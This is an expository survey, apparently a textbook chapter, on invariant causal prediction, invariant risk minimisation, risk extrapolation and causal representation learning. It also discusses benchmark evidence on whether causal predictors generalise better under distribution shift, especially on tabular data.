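1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether the outcome has the same relation to those inputs in every environment. Discard the subset if the test rejects this at level α.
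2. Report the inputs that all the surviving subsets have in common.

A fast version of the test fits one linear regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The developer does not need to know why the environments differ, as long as nothing has changed the mechanism that produces the outcome.

In the linear model of the previous section, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. If two environments differ only in how much X₁ varies, the four tests give the following results with plenty of data.

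| Inputs | Relation to Y across the two environments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Y varies more where X₁ does | Discarded |
| X₁ | Same | Survives |
| X₂ | Different, because X₂ is a better guide to Y where Y varies more | Discarded |
| X₁ and X₂ | Same | Survives |

X₁, the true cause, is the only variable that all the surviving subsets share. The subset that also contains X₂ survived because Y's effect on X₂ happened to be equally strong in both environments. A developer who picked the largest surviving subset would therefore have included an effect of Y.

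If all the causal parents of Y are on record and the tests are valid, then

P(every reported input is a causal parent of Y) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is short. The full set of parents is one of the subsets tested, and its relation to Y is the same in every environment, so the test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test keeps it, every reported input must belong to it. Ten inputs require 1,024 tests, but the error rate needs no correction for the number of tests, because the method can report an input that isn't a parent only if it wrongly rejects the true set.

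The guarantee limits false claims but not missed causes. An empty answer always satisfies it, and empty answers are common. If the environments above had differed only in the strength of Y's effect on X₂, Y would have had the same distribution in both. The empty subset would then have survived, so the surviving subsets would have had no variable in common. With only one environment, the empty subset always survives.

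The answer can be empty even when the environments clearly differ. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that two regions differ only in how many people smoke. The relation between tar and cancer is then the same in both regions, and so is the relation between smoking and cancer. Tar alone and smoking alone both pass the invariance test, and because these two subsets share no input, their intersection is empty. Small samples make an empty answer more likely because weak tests reject few subsets.

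*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that the relation stays invariant when inputs that are not effects of the outcome are added to the causal parents. The parents are therefore at best the smallest invariant set, and only under two conditions on the environments. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) has similar requirements: omitting a true predictor or adding a spurious one must break the invariance, and a spurious predictor must not be able to compensate exactly for a missing true one.

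A developer with a single data set might try to create environments by splitting it. A random split is useless because both halves have the same distribution. Splitting by a variable that the outcome affects can destroy the relation the developer is looking for. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds when the data are split by any variable that the outcome does not influence, such as one fixed before the outcome occurs. Such a split may not reveal much, however.

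The gene-activity data divided naturally into environments, because experimenters had switched off various genes in some samples and none in others. One gene's activity varied clearly more in the altered samples. The difference was no longer significant once the analysts accounted for a second gene's activity, so the second gene became a candidate cause. The method would report it as a cause only if every subset that survived testing included it.

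Searching every subset of inputs quickly becomes impractical, since 40 inputs have about a trillion subsets. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that even deciding whether two environments share a non-trivial invariant predictor is NP-hard, including when all relations are linear. If P ≠ NP, as is conjectured, no fast method can solve every case, but the same paper gives an efficient method that works under extra conditions. When the variables are recorded, a few environments may be enough to infer causal directions. In simulations with five variables, *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) inferred these directions significantly better than chance from three sufficiently different environments, and adding more did not reduce the error.

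### Invariant risk minimisation

Choosing subsets of inputs makes no sense for a photograph. The relation between a cow's shape and the label "cow" may be stable, but no subset of pixels contains the shape. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed learning a *representation* φ, which maps the raw inputs to features, together with a classifier w, which maps the features to a prediction. The best classifier for those features should be the same in every training environment. Background colour fails this requirement if 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, because the best weight on green then differs between the two countries.

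*Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, states this as one optimisation inside another:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of φ has a lower risk than w.

Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e, and w∘φ means applying φ and then w. Checking the condition requires solving a separate training problem for every environment each time φ changes, which is too slow for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let φ make the whole prediction and reduced w to a single number that multiplies it, fixed at 1. The practical version, IRMv1, is

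minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(φ) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w·φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

If scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would lower the risk in some environment, the slope of the risk with respect to that scaling is not zero, and IRMv1 adds a penalty. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and when λ is zero, IRMv1 is ordinary ERM.

The experimenters tested the method on a task built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a predictor that identified every digit perfectly from its shape would match the label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test environment.

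| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on uncoloured digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied on colour, which was the better predictor in training. IRM mostly ignored colour, and its accuracy came within about six points of that of a network that never saw colour. But the comparison favours IRM, because the experimenters chose its settings partly by looking at accuracy in the test environment, which a developer facing a new environment could not do.

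### Equalising the risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty. A predictor that relies on an unstable feature will usually do better in some environments than in others, so the simplest form of *risk extrapolation* penalises the variance of the risks:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β Var(R₁, …, Rₘ).

In the coloured-digits task, a predictor that uses colour errs on 20% of cases in one training environment and 10% in the other, so its error rates have a sum of 0.3 and a variance of 0.0025. A predictor that uses shape errs on 25% in both, giving a sum of 0.5 and a variance of zero. If the loss is the error rate, the shape predictor has the lower objective when β, the weight on the variance, is above 80. Training then favours ignoring colour, even though this increases errors in both training environments.

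With Arjovsky and colleagues' settings, the method reached 68.7% on the test digits, about the same as IRM. It did better than IRM when the experimenters also changed how common the digits, classes or shades of colour were, because IRM's penalty does not protect against covariate shift. It did poorly when some environments were noisier than others. If one hospital's diagnoses contain more errors, even the correct predictor has a higher risk there, so the method penalises that predictor.

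Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, three different interventions on each input are enough to ensure that a predictor with equal risks uses the true causal coefficients. The proof assumes that all the causes are observed and that the outcome is equally predictable at all values of the inputs.

### How many environments are enough?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with hidden invariant and environmental features. The label's relation to the invariant features is fixed, while its relation to the environmental features, such as background colour, differs between environments. If the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. With an equal number or fewer environments, the predictor with the lowest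 IRM objective generally relies on some of the environmental features.

For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1 and there are two environmental features, each with a variance of 1. Among cases labelled +1, their averages are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. For cases labelled −1, the signs reverse. Each feature has a different relation to the label in the two environments, but their sum averages 3 in both for cases labelled +1, and −3 for cases labelled −1. The sum looks invariant, and using it lowers the risk. A third environment with averages of 1 and 1 would show that it is not invariant, because the sum there averages only 2 for cases labelled +1. With 100 environmental features, ruling out every such combination would generally take 101 environments.

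Few image collections have close to that many environments. The theorem in the original IRM paper already required more environments as the number of inputs grew, but Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out that two had been enough in their experiments. Those experiments had essentially one environmental feature, colour, so Rosenfeld and colleagues' rule also predicts that two environments would be enough.

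When the inputs are a nonlinear function of the hidden features, more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on cases that resemble the training environments, and all the features, as ERM would, on other cases. With 100 environmental features, one such predictor differs from the ideal one on fewer than four training cases in a million, so its penalty is tiny and its training loss can be slightly lower than the ideal predictor's. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly every case, and it is almost always wrong if the correlations there have reversed strongly enough.

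The construction also applies to risk extrapolation and similar methods. It proves that their objectives fail to rule out such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Still, in the nonlinear case, this removes the theoretical basis for the claim that these methods perform well far from the training data. The exception is when the training environments cover the whole range of possible ones, and then ERM should do about as well.

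### When the practical penalty misses the invariance

Simplifying IRM to IRMv1 causes a separate failure, which adding more environments does not necessarily fix. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured digits to two bits, shape and colour, so that the exact solutions can be calculated. Suppose shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test. The table gives half the expected squared error when the labels are +1 and −1.

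| Method | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 75% | Colour matches 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

With its penalty fully enforced, the practical version relies on colour even more than ERM does. The exact condition requires the average label for any given output to be the same in every environment. The practical condition requires only that scaling all the outputs would not reduce the loss, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. When shape and colour both point to +1, this predictor outputs 0.96, but the average label in the test environment is 0. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, it outputs 0.29, but the average label is 0.98. The output is far too high in the first case and far too low in the second, yet the predictor meets the practical condition because scaling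 its outputs would not reduce the loss.

Adding any number of training environments would not change the result if colour matched the label more than 72% of the time in each new one. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on digits coloured in these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM, not worse. It still did much better than ERM on the original task.

Sampling noise makes λ hard to choose. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which strictly enforcing the practical condition finds the right predictor, then moved the probabilities by at most half a percentage point, as happens in a finite sample. The only predictor that still met the condition in all three was one that always outputs zero. A developer must therefore use a moderate penalty, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

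Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, keep the idea of a penalty but change what must stay fixed across environments. Their method fixes the average prediction given the label, whereas IRM fixes the average label given the prediction. The practical version of their method requires the average of f(X)·Y to be the same in every environment. For linear problems, they prove that this condition removes every spurious feature if there are more environments than spurious features. In a version of the coloured digits with 10% label noise, the test loss was 0.73 for ERM, 0.47 for the better of two ways of training IRMv1, and 0.29 for the new method, compared with 0.24 for a predictor that ignored colour by design.

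### Where IRM has the advantage

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data ERM and IRM need under different kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, both methods approach the same predictor as the data grow and need similar amounts of data, so there is no clear reason to prefer IRM. If the inputs include effects of the outcome, or share hidden causes with it, ERM settles on the wrong predictor however much data it has, while IRM gets close to the right one. The amount of data IRM needs in these cases grows only moderately with the precision required.

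They tested this on four versions of the coloured digits. IRM did much better than ERM when colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. Neither method was clearly better when the correlation between colour and label came from how the experimenters selected cases, which left P(Y | X) unchanged.

This result is compatible with the failures above because it assumes many environments. For relations that are polynomials of degree p in n inputs, the number required grows like n to the power p. With ten inputs and degree 2, that is roughly 100 environments. The theory therefore supports IRM for problems with a few unstable features, many varied environments, and a shift that is not just covariate shift.

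### Different graphs call for different invariances

A developer who uses any of these methods makes a causal assumption by choosing what should stay fixed. In the clinic example, the factory closure changed the chance of depression given bad sleep but not the distribution of sleep given mood. IRM would therefore treat sleep as a spurious feature and penalise its use. A method that requires the distribution of features given the outcome to stay fixed, which is close to what Huh and Baidya do, would keep it. Beside the noisy road, where sleep affects mood, IRM's requirement is right and the other is wrong. Tests on the coloured digits cannot distinguish the two requirements, because shape satisfies both.

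Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to make this choice from the data. They consider three causal structures, each with its own requirement:

- The outcome produces the inputs, and the features must have the same distribution in every environment once the outcome is known.
- The inputs produce the outcome and share hidden causes with one another, and the outcome must have the same distribution once the features are known.
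- A hidden cause affects both the outcome and some of the inputs, and the features must have the same distribution overall.

Behnam and Wang's method trains with all three requirements and gradually shifts weight to the one the features can meet while still predicting well. It relies on the idea that features can meet a wrong requirement only by discarding useful information. The guarantees hold only if the environments differ in several ways at once, and the problem as stated has one true structure. Their motivating example, a hospital where symptoms, biomarkers and vital signs follow three different structures, does not obviously fit that description.

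### Recovering hidden causes from images and text

The pixels of an image depend on hidden variables, such as the position of a cow and the brightness of the sun, and the causal relations hold among those variables, not among the pixels. Likewise, the words of a review depend on the writer's opinion and the product. *Causal representation learning*, in the strict sense, tries to recover the hidden variables from the pixels or words, often along with the causal graph that connects them.

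In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot achieve this without further assumptions, even in the easy case where the hidden variables are independent. To see why, let brightness z₁ and position z₂ be independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These two mixtures are also independent and normal, with the same mean and variance. Any process that produces pictures from z₁ and z₂ can be rewritten as one that produces the same pictures from a and b. A developer who sees only the pictures cannot tell which pair produced them, no matter how many pictures there are. The theorem constructs such alternatives for any set of two or more independent continuous variables.

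A second environment can distinguish the true variables from a and b. Suppose brightness has a variance of 4 there and position is unchanged. The true variables are still independent, but a and b now have a correlation of 0.6. If the developer knows that the true variables are independent in both environments and that the pictures depend on them linearly, only the true pair fits, up to order, signs and scale. An environment that changed both variances equally would not help, because a and b would remain independent.

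Similar results cover hidden variables that affect one another. Chandler Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that if all relations are linear, the hidden variables can be recovered with one intervention on each that cuts it off from its usual causes. If one variable lacks an intervention, recovery can be impossible. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues showed in the same year that two different interventions of this kind on each variable are enough when the relations are nonlinear and of unknown form, under some technical conditions. A laboratory could run these experiments, but there is no reason to expect photographs collected from the web to include such interventions.

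Stable prediction requires less than full recovery. The developer only has to separate the stable features as a group from the unstable ones. If brightness and position both had stable relations to the outcome, for example, a predictor could use a and b just as well. But even this separation can be impossible. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers a model in which environments differ only in the averages of the spurious features for each label. It proves that if those averages are the same in all the training environments, the stable and spurious features can't be separated at any sample size. In the coloured digits example, this would happen if colour matched the label equally often in both training environments.

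The methods have lagged well behind the theory. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested representative methods on measurements from an optical experiment whose controls they set themselves, so they knew the true causes. None recovered those causes consistently. To find out why, they replaced the real measurements with simpler simulated ones, and most of the methods failed on those too. Some also relied on assumptions about how the hidden variables produce the measurements that did not hold for the real apparatus.

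Newer work makes progress by narrowing the problem. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) deals mainly with hidden variables that are either on or off. It proves that the data identify these variables under its assumptions, then estimates how they produce the observations and searches for the causal graph among them. In one test on images of balls in a tray, individual recovered variables corresponded to a ball at a particular place, and the estimated graph was consistent with the process that produced the images. The developer still has to specify the number of hidden variables in advance.

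## Do causal predictors do better on real data?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was designed for shifts like the one in the coloured digits, where colour matched most labels in training but few in the test. In later comparisons on photographs, hospital records and surveys, where no one had deliberately reversed a correlation, ordinary training by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) has usually done as well as causal methods or better.

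### Tests on images and medical data

In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a suite of tests built on seven image collections. One collection, PACS, shows seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Each style counts as an environment, and a method trains on three of them and is tested on the fourth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 15 methods and found none that consistently did significantly better than ERM.

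Tuning explains part of the result. Every method has settings to choose, such as the weight of IRM's penalty, and the experiments on coloured digits used the test environment to help choose them. Most of the gains on that task vanished when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings without it. Another suite, WILDS, covers seven real data sets, including satellite images, tissue samples and product reviews. In its original tests, neither IRM nor the one other method tried beat ERM on any of the seven.

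*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared eight training methods, including ERM, on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sources. On the X-rays, no method consistently improved on ERM, even though medicine seems a more promising field for causal methods because hospitals differ in ways that doctors understand.

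Newer methods have done somewhat better on DomainBed. In October 2026 Behnam and Wang reported that their method, which tries to infer from the data which relation stays fixed, raised average accuracy by about two to four points on three of the image collections. IRM and risk extrapolation still showed no consistent gain. The advantage disappeared when Behnam and Wang trained the whole network instead of only part of it, with photographs as the unseen style in PACS. Their method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are an easy case because the network had already learned from many photographs, so this result doesn't show whether the gains on sketches and cartoons would also disappear.

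### TableShift

Hospitals, banks and governments keep most of their records as tables, with one row per person and one column per input. All 15 tasks in the TableShift benchmark use such tables to predict a yes-or-no outcome. For each of the 19 methods, Gardner and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the combination that was most accurate on held-out data from the training environments. They then measured the *shift gap*, accuracy in the new environment minus accuracy in the training environments.

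No method consistently beat boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The boosted trees' accuracy fell by 1.25 points when they predicted high incomes in a new region of the United States, by 4.48 points for diabetes in people of a different race, and by 34.49 points for pupils' answers in a new school. Robust methods that reduced this drop generally did not improve accuracy in the new environment.

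Only ten of the 15 tasks have more than one training environment, which methods such as IRM require. Gardner and colleagues also kept only tasks on which well-tuned standard models had a clear shift gap. If anything, this should have favoured robust methods, because it excluded tasks where they had no clear gap to reduce.

### All the inputs, or only the causes?

These benchmarks tested training methods, and a causal method can fail because it does not find the causes. Nastl and Hardt removed that difficulty by choosing the causes themselves. They took 14 of the TableShift tasks and added two more, on the use of medical care and on poverty. After consulting published research and a medical practitioner, they sorted the inputs for each task:

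- *Causal* inputs almost certainly affect the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- *Arguably causal* inputs include all the causal ones, plus those that plausibly affect the outcome or whose influence may run both ways.
- *Anti-causal* inputs are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

The diabetes prediction task has 25 inputs. Sex, education, marital status and former smoking count as causal. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis leads people to change how they live. Six inputs, including high blood pressure and heart disease, count as anti-causal, meaning they are treated as effects of diabetes. The income prediction task has 23 inputs, and the four causal ones are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education and occupation are arguably causal, since income also pays for tuition.

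Nastl and Hardt tried 50 combinations of settings for each set of inputs and each method, and they too chose among them without using data from the new environment. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy in both the training and new environments, within the margin of error. The models with the arguably causal inputs likewise did at least as well as those with the causal inputs in all 16.

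The causal inputs did not give more stable accuracy either. In seven tasks, the shift gap was significantly smaller with all the inputs than with the causal ones. The causal inputs had the smaller gap only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

The results for anti-causal inputs are the hardest to reconcile with a rule of using only causes. In the five tasks that had such inputs, they predicted no better on their own than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two of those tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

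Automatic causal methods did no better than picking the causes by hand. IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods never improved on standard models that used the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction identified at least one cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Another search algorithm classified the number of weeks worked as a cause of unemployment, when it is an effect.

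Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few mistakes in sorting the inputs could explain the result. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of inputs for each task. Subsets did clearly better than the full set only in the task about pupils' answers, and all of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly, so this exception doesn't support selecting causal inputs.

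*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a similar result from a group that favours causal inputs. Its model uses only direct causes to predict what happens to intensive-care patients. The model did well on unfamiliar data, but a version with all the inputs did better.

### Why weak predictors have large shift gaps

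In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks. The table gives the accuracy of boosted trees, averaged over five randomly chosen combinations of settings.

| Inputs | Training environments | New environment | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

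Nearly all the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal inputs. The remaining inputs raise accuracy in the new environment by only 0.3 points, and for a neural network they lower it from 73.8% to 73.3%. These results are strong evidence against using only a short list of inputs that are certain to be causes, but much weaker evidence against using every plausible cause.

A model with little information mostly predicts the more common outcome, so its accuracy changes with how common that outcome is. Nastl and Hardt found that models with only causal inputs essentially predicted the more common outcome in seven of their 16 tasks. The larger fall in accuracy for the causal inputs therefore does not show that causal relations are less stable.

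Other results from Reddy and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They tuned three methods on five tasks, running each five times. ERM with a neural network averaged 83.7% accuracy in the training environments and 80.9% in the new one, against 67.7% and 65.5% for IRM. But on income, IRM had the same score in all five runs, which suggests that it gave everyone the same answer. On diabetes, it averaged 42.5% with a standard deviation of 36.5 points, which is consistent with two runs that classified everyone as healthy and three that classified everyone as diabetic. If so, the accuracy of a constant guess can be calculated for both tasks.

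| Task and predictor | Training environments | New environment | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, constant guess | 67.9% | 60.2% | 7.7 |
| Income, ERM | 82.9% | 81.5% | 1.5 |
| Diabetes, constant guess | 87.3% | 82.6% | 4.7 |
| Diabetes, ERM | 87.7% | 83.2% | 4.4 |

On income, the informative predictor lost much less accuracy than the constant guess, because its inputs largely accounted for the higher incomes in the new region. On diabetes, it was barely more accurate than predicting that no one has the disease, and nearly all of its drop in accuracy came from diabetes being more common in the new population. Accuracy is a crude measure when one outcome is much more common than the other, but Nastl and Hardt's findings also held under balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

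IRM's scores on these tasks are also poor evidence about invariance. A method that predicts the same outcome for everyone has learned nothing, possibly because of the training procedure or the penalty weight.

### Were the causal inputs really the causes?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that Nastl and Hardt's experiments did not meet the conditions of the theory. They examined income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks in which using only causal inputs had done worst relative to using all inputs. Nastl and Hardt's appendix plots the concept shift for each input. Many of the inputs labelled causal had the largest shifts, including race and place of birth in the income task, while many non-causal inputs had little or none. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong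 or there were hidden confounders.

A third explanation is that the causes were genuine but the list was incomplete. Suppose that 60% of people with a degree and 20% of people without one have a high income, wherever they live or were born. If half the immigrants in one region have degrees, 40% of them have high incomes. If only a tenth of the immigrants in another region have degrees, 24% of them have high incomes. The relation between place of birth and income differs between the regions, even though the relation between education and income is the same in both.

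The guarantee for causal predictors applies to predictors that use *all* of the outcome's direct causes. Nastl and Hardt's short list for income leaves out education, so the guarantee may not apply to it. This objection is weaker for their broader list, which includes education. Even the broader list did no better than using every feature, although it may still lack causes that nobody recorded.

To show when causal inputs do help, Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome

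y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal input, r is a set of non-causal inputs, and b·r is a weighted sum of them. The number s is 1 in training. When it was also 1 in the test, linear regression on all the inputs did better. When it was −1, regression on x alone did better.

The relation need not reverse for this to happen. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1 and b·r has variance v, the expected squared errors are

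- all inputs: 1 + (1 − s)²v,
- x alone: 1 + s²v.

The causal predictor therefore does better once s falls below ½. The simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because its designers chose which relation would change. Its equation also uses r to generate y, so r would be a cause of y if the equation were read as structural.

*Feature salience* (2026) points out that a correlation due to a confounder can be very stable if the confounder affects both variables through natural processes that work the same way everywhere. In the toy lung cancer example, yellow fingers would still predict cancer in any town where smoking stains fingers and people don't remove the stains. Dropping a non-causal input like this loses information and gives no protection unless that relation changes.

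Omitting a useful input also tends to increase error more than including a useless one. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, using 3,450 simulated tasks without distribution shift. The *Markov boundary* of an outcome is its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a model has these, no other input adds information about the outcome. Giving models only the true boundary reduced the typical error by 35% for one simple form of linear regression, but by only 4% for boosted trees, which already ignore most useless inputs.

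In practice, the developer has to estimate the boundary, and models that used estimated boundaries rarely beat models that used every input. For every type of model that Wan and colleagues tested, omitting a useful input did more harm than including an unnecessary one. More data can reduce the harm from an unnecessary input but cannot replace the information in a missing one. A deliberately cautious list of causes, like Nastl and Hardt's shorter one, omits useful inputs, which is the more harmful mistake.

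### When a hidden confounder shifts

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders that differ between environments. A state's economic policy, for example, may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps, but it does not appear in the survey. A change in policy can then simultaneously alter the distributions of inputs and outcomes and the relation between them. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) studies the same kind of shift.

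In the linear version of their simulation, the confounder U has an average μ that differs between environments, and

- X := 0.3U + noise
- Y := X − 2U + noise.

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. The training environments have μ = −2 and μ = 2. If U and the noise terms each have variance 1 within an environment, the regression line of Y on X has a slope of +0.45 in each environment but −1.07 in the pooled data. The environment with high values of U has higher X and much lower Y, and this difference outweighs the upward trend within each environment. This reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, IRM and risk extrapolation also got the direction of the effect wrong.

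A slope that misestimates the effect of X can still be useful for prediction. The table gives expected squared errors in two new environments, calculated from the equations.

| Predictor | μ = 0 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on X | 7.2 | 37.6 |
| True effect of X (predict Y = X) | 5.0 | 69.0 |
| X and the environment's average X | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| X and U | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When μ is 4, the true causal effect gives the worst predictions. A high X is a sign of a high U, which lowers Y, and ERM uses that information while the causal function ignores it. The theorem that causal predictors have the lowest worst-case risk doesn't apply here, because it requires the distribution of the outcome given the recorded causes to stay the same, and the shift in U changes that distribution.

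Adding the average of X in each environment works much better, because the average gives information about μ. This requires a batch of inputs from the new environment, but no outcomes, and assumes that the straight line from two training environments still holds at μ = 4. In nonlinear simulations, such averages helped less than *proxies*, which are extra inputs that U also affects. Non-causal inputs may help on real data because some of them are proxies for unrecorded causes.

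Reddy and colleagues also offer a theorem, stated in terms of mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | C) measures the same thing once C is known. For features φ of the inputs, an outcome Y and an environment E,

I(φ; Y) = I(φ; Y | E) + D,

where D = I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ) = I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y).

According to the theorem, D is zero if a hidden confounder shifts between environments and the inputs either all cause the outcome or are all effects of it. The features then carry only the information about the outcome that they carry within each environment, so a model should learn the relation specific to each environment instead of one invariant relation.

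The proof does not establish this. It relies on the claims that one expression for D cannot be negative and the other cannot be positive. Since the two expressions are always equal, both claims hold only if D is zero, which the assumptions do not ensure. For example, suppose X has almost no effect on Y, and the confounder is constant within each environment but raises both X and Y in one of them. X is then nearly useless for predicting Y within an environment but informative in the pooled data, so D is positive. The simulation is better evidence than the theorem that environment-specific relations can matter.

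### Accuracy on the line

In benchmarks of this kind, plotting each model's accuracy in the training environments against its accuracy in the new environment often gives points close to a rising straight line. John Miller and colleagues found this pattern in image classification and called it "accuracy on the line" in 2021. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 across their tabular tasks and models, though some of it arises from combining easy and hard tasks. Accuracy in the training environments and the change in how common each outcome was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in the new environments.

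The pattern suggests that developers should improve accuracy on the data they have and expect the improvement to carry over to other environments. Nastl and Hardt offer a partial explanation. If environments differ only by covariate shift, the best possible classifier is the same in all of them, so a model that comes close to it in one environment should do well in the others, provided it has seen enough cases of every kind.

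The pattern also limits what a benchmark can show about causal methods. In the coloured digits' training data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time on average. Suppose a model uses colour for a share q of cases, chosen at random, and shape for the rest. Its accuracy is 75 + 10q percent in training and 75 + 5q percent in a new environment where colour matches 80% of labels. Models that rely more on colour do better in both places, so they lie on a rising line, and a method that ignores colour looks worse. If colour matches only 10% of labels in the new environment, accuracy there is 75 − 65q percent and the line slopes steeply down.

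Machlanski and colleagues make a similar point about the size of the shift, and refer to the reversal of spurious correlations, a condition that Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues discussed in 2024. A method cannot score better by avoiding these correlations on a benchmark where they neither reverse nor weaken greatly. Such a benchmark can show that avoiding them was unnecessary for the shifts it contains, which is useful if the developer expects similar shifts when the model is in use.

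Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls for some people. Suppose colour still matches 85% of labels for nine tenths of the new cases, but only 10% for the other tenth. Colour then matches 77.5% of labels overall, and overall accuracy is 75 + 2.5q percent, which still rises with q. For the affected tenth, accuracy falls from 75% to 10% as q goes from 0 to 1. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would choose the model with q = 1, which is the least accurate for this group.

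Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a reversal directly by adding an artificial input to real intensive-care records. The input equalled the outcome except in a chosen share of cases. In one version, this share averaged 10% in the training environments and was 90% in the test. Some methods did slightly better than ERM in such tests, but only when the artificial input was strongly related to the outcome in training. These methods seem to show an advantage only when there is a reversal, and even then the advantage can be small.

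### How common is concept shift in tables?

Whether the causal methods had a fair chance on the tabular tasks depends partly on how much the relation between inputs and outcomes changed (concept shift), and the evidence on this is weak. The shift gaps in TableShift had no clear relation to Gardner and colleagues' measure of concept shift, which leaves open how much there was. Machlanski and colleagues' reading of the plots suggests large shifts for some inputs, but each plot considers only one input, so an omitted cause such as education can produce the same pattern.

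Reddy and colleagues tried to measure concept shift conditional on all the inputs, as I(Y; E | X). For seven of their eight tasks, the estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13 bits. Those values are impossible, because a yes-or-no outcome has at most 1 bit of uncertainty. The estimates therefore cannot support the conclusion that concept shift is widespread in these data, or that hidden confounders cause it.

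On the income task, ERM lost only 1.5 points where a constant guess would have lost 7.7. This is indirect evidence that the relation between the full set of inputs and income changed little. Place of birth alone may have an unstable relation to income, as Machlanski and colleagues observed, while the full set of inputs has a fairly stable one.

### Where the burden of proof lies

The results in this dispute are consistent with the causal theorems, but the data often fail to meet the theorems' conditions. Surveys and hospital records seldom include every direct cause, and the shifts in these benchmarks were often mild enough that non-causal inputs stayed useful. Kostin and colleagues add that the available environments are usually not enough to identify which inputs are safe, and that the safe ones may predict poorly.

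Nastl and Hardt therefore place the burden of proof on proponents of causal methods. That is reasonable for tables like the ones they studied, and a developer working with such data should probably include any input they have no specific reason to distrust. It is less reasonable in settings where someone can identify a relation that is about to stop holding.

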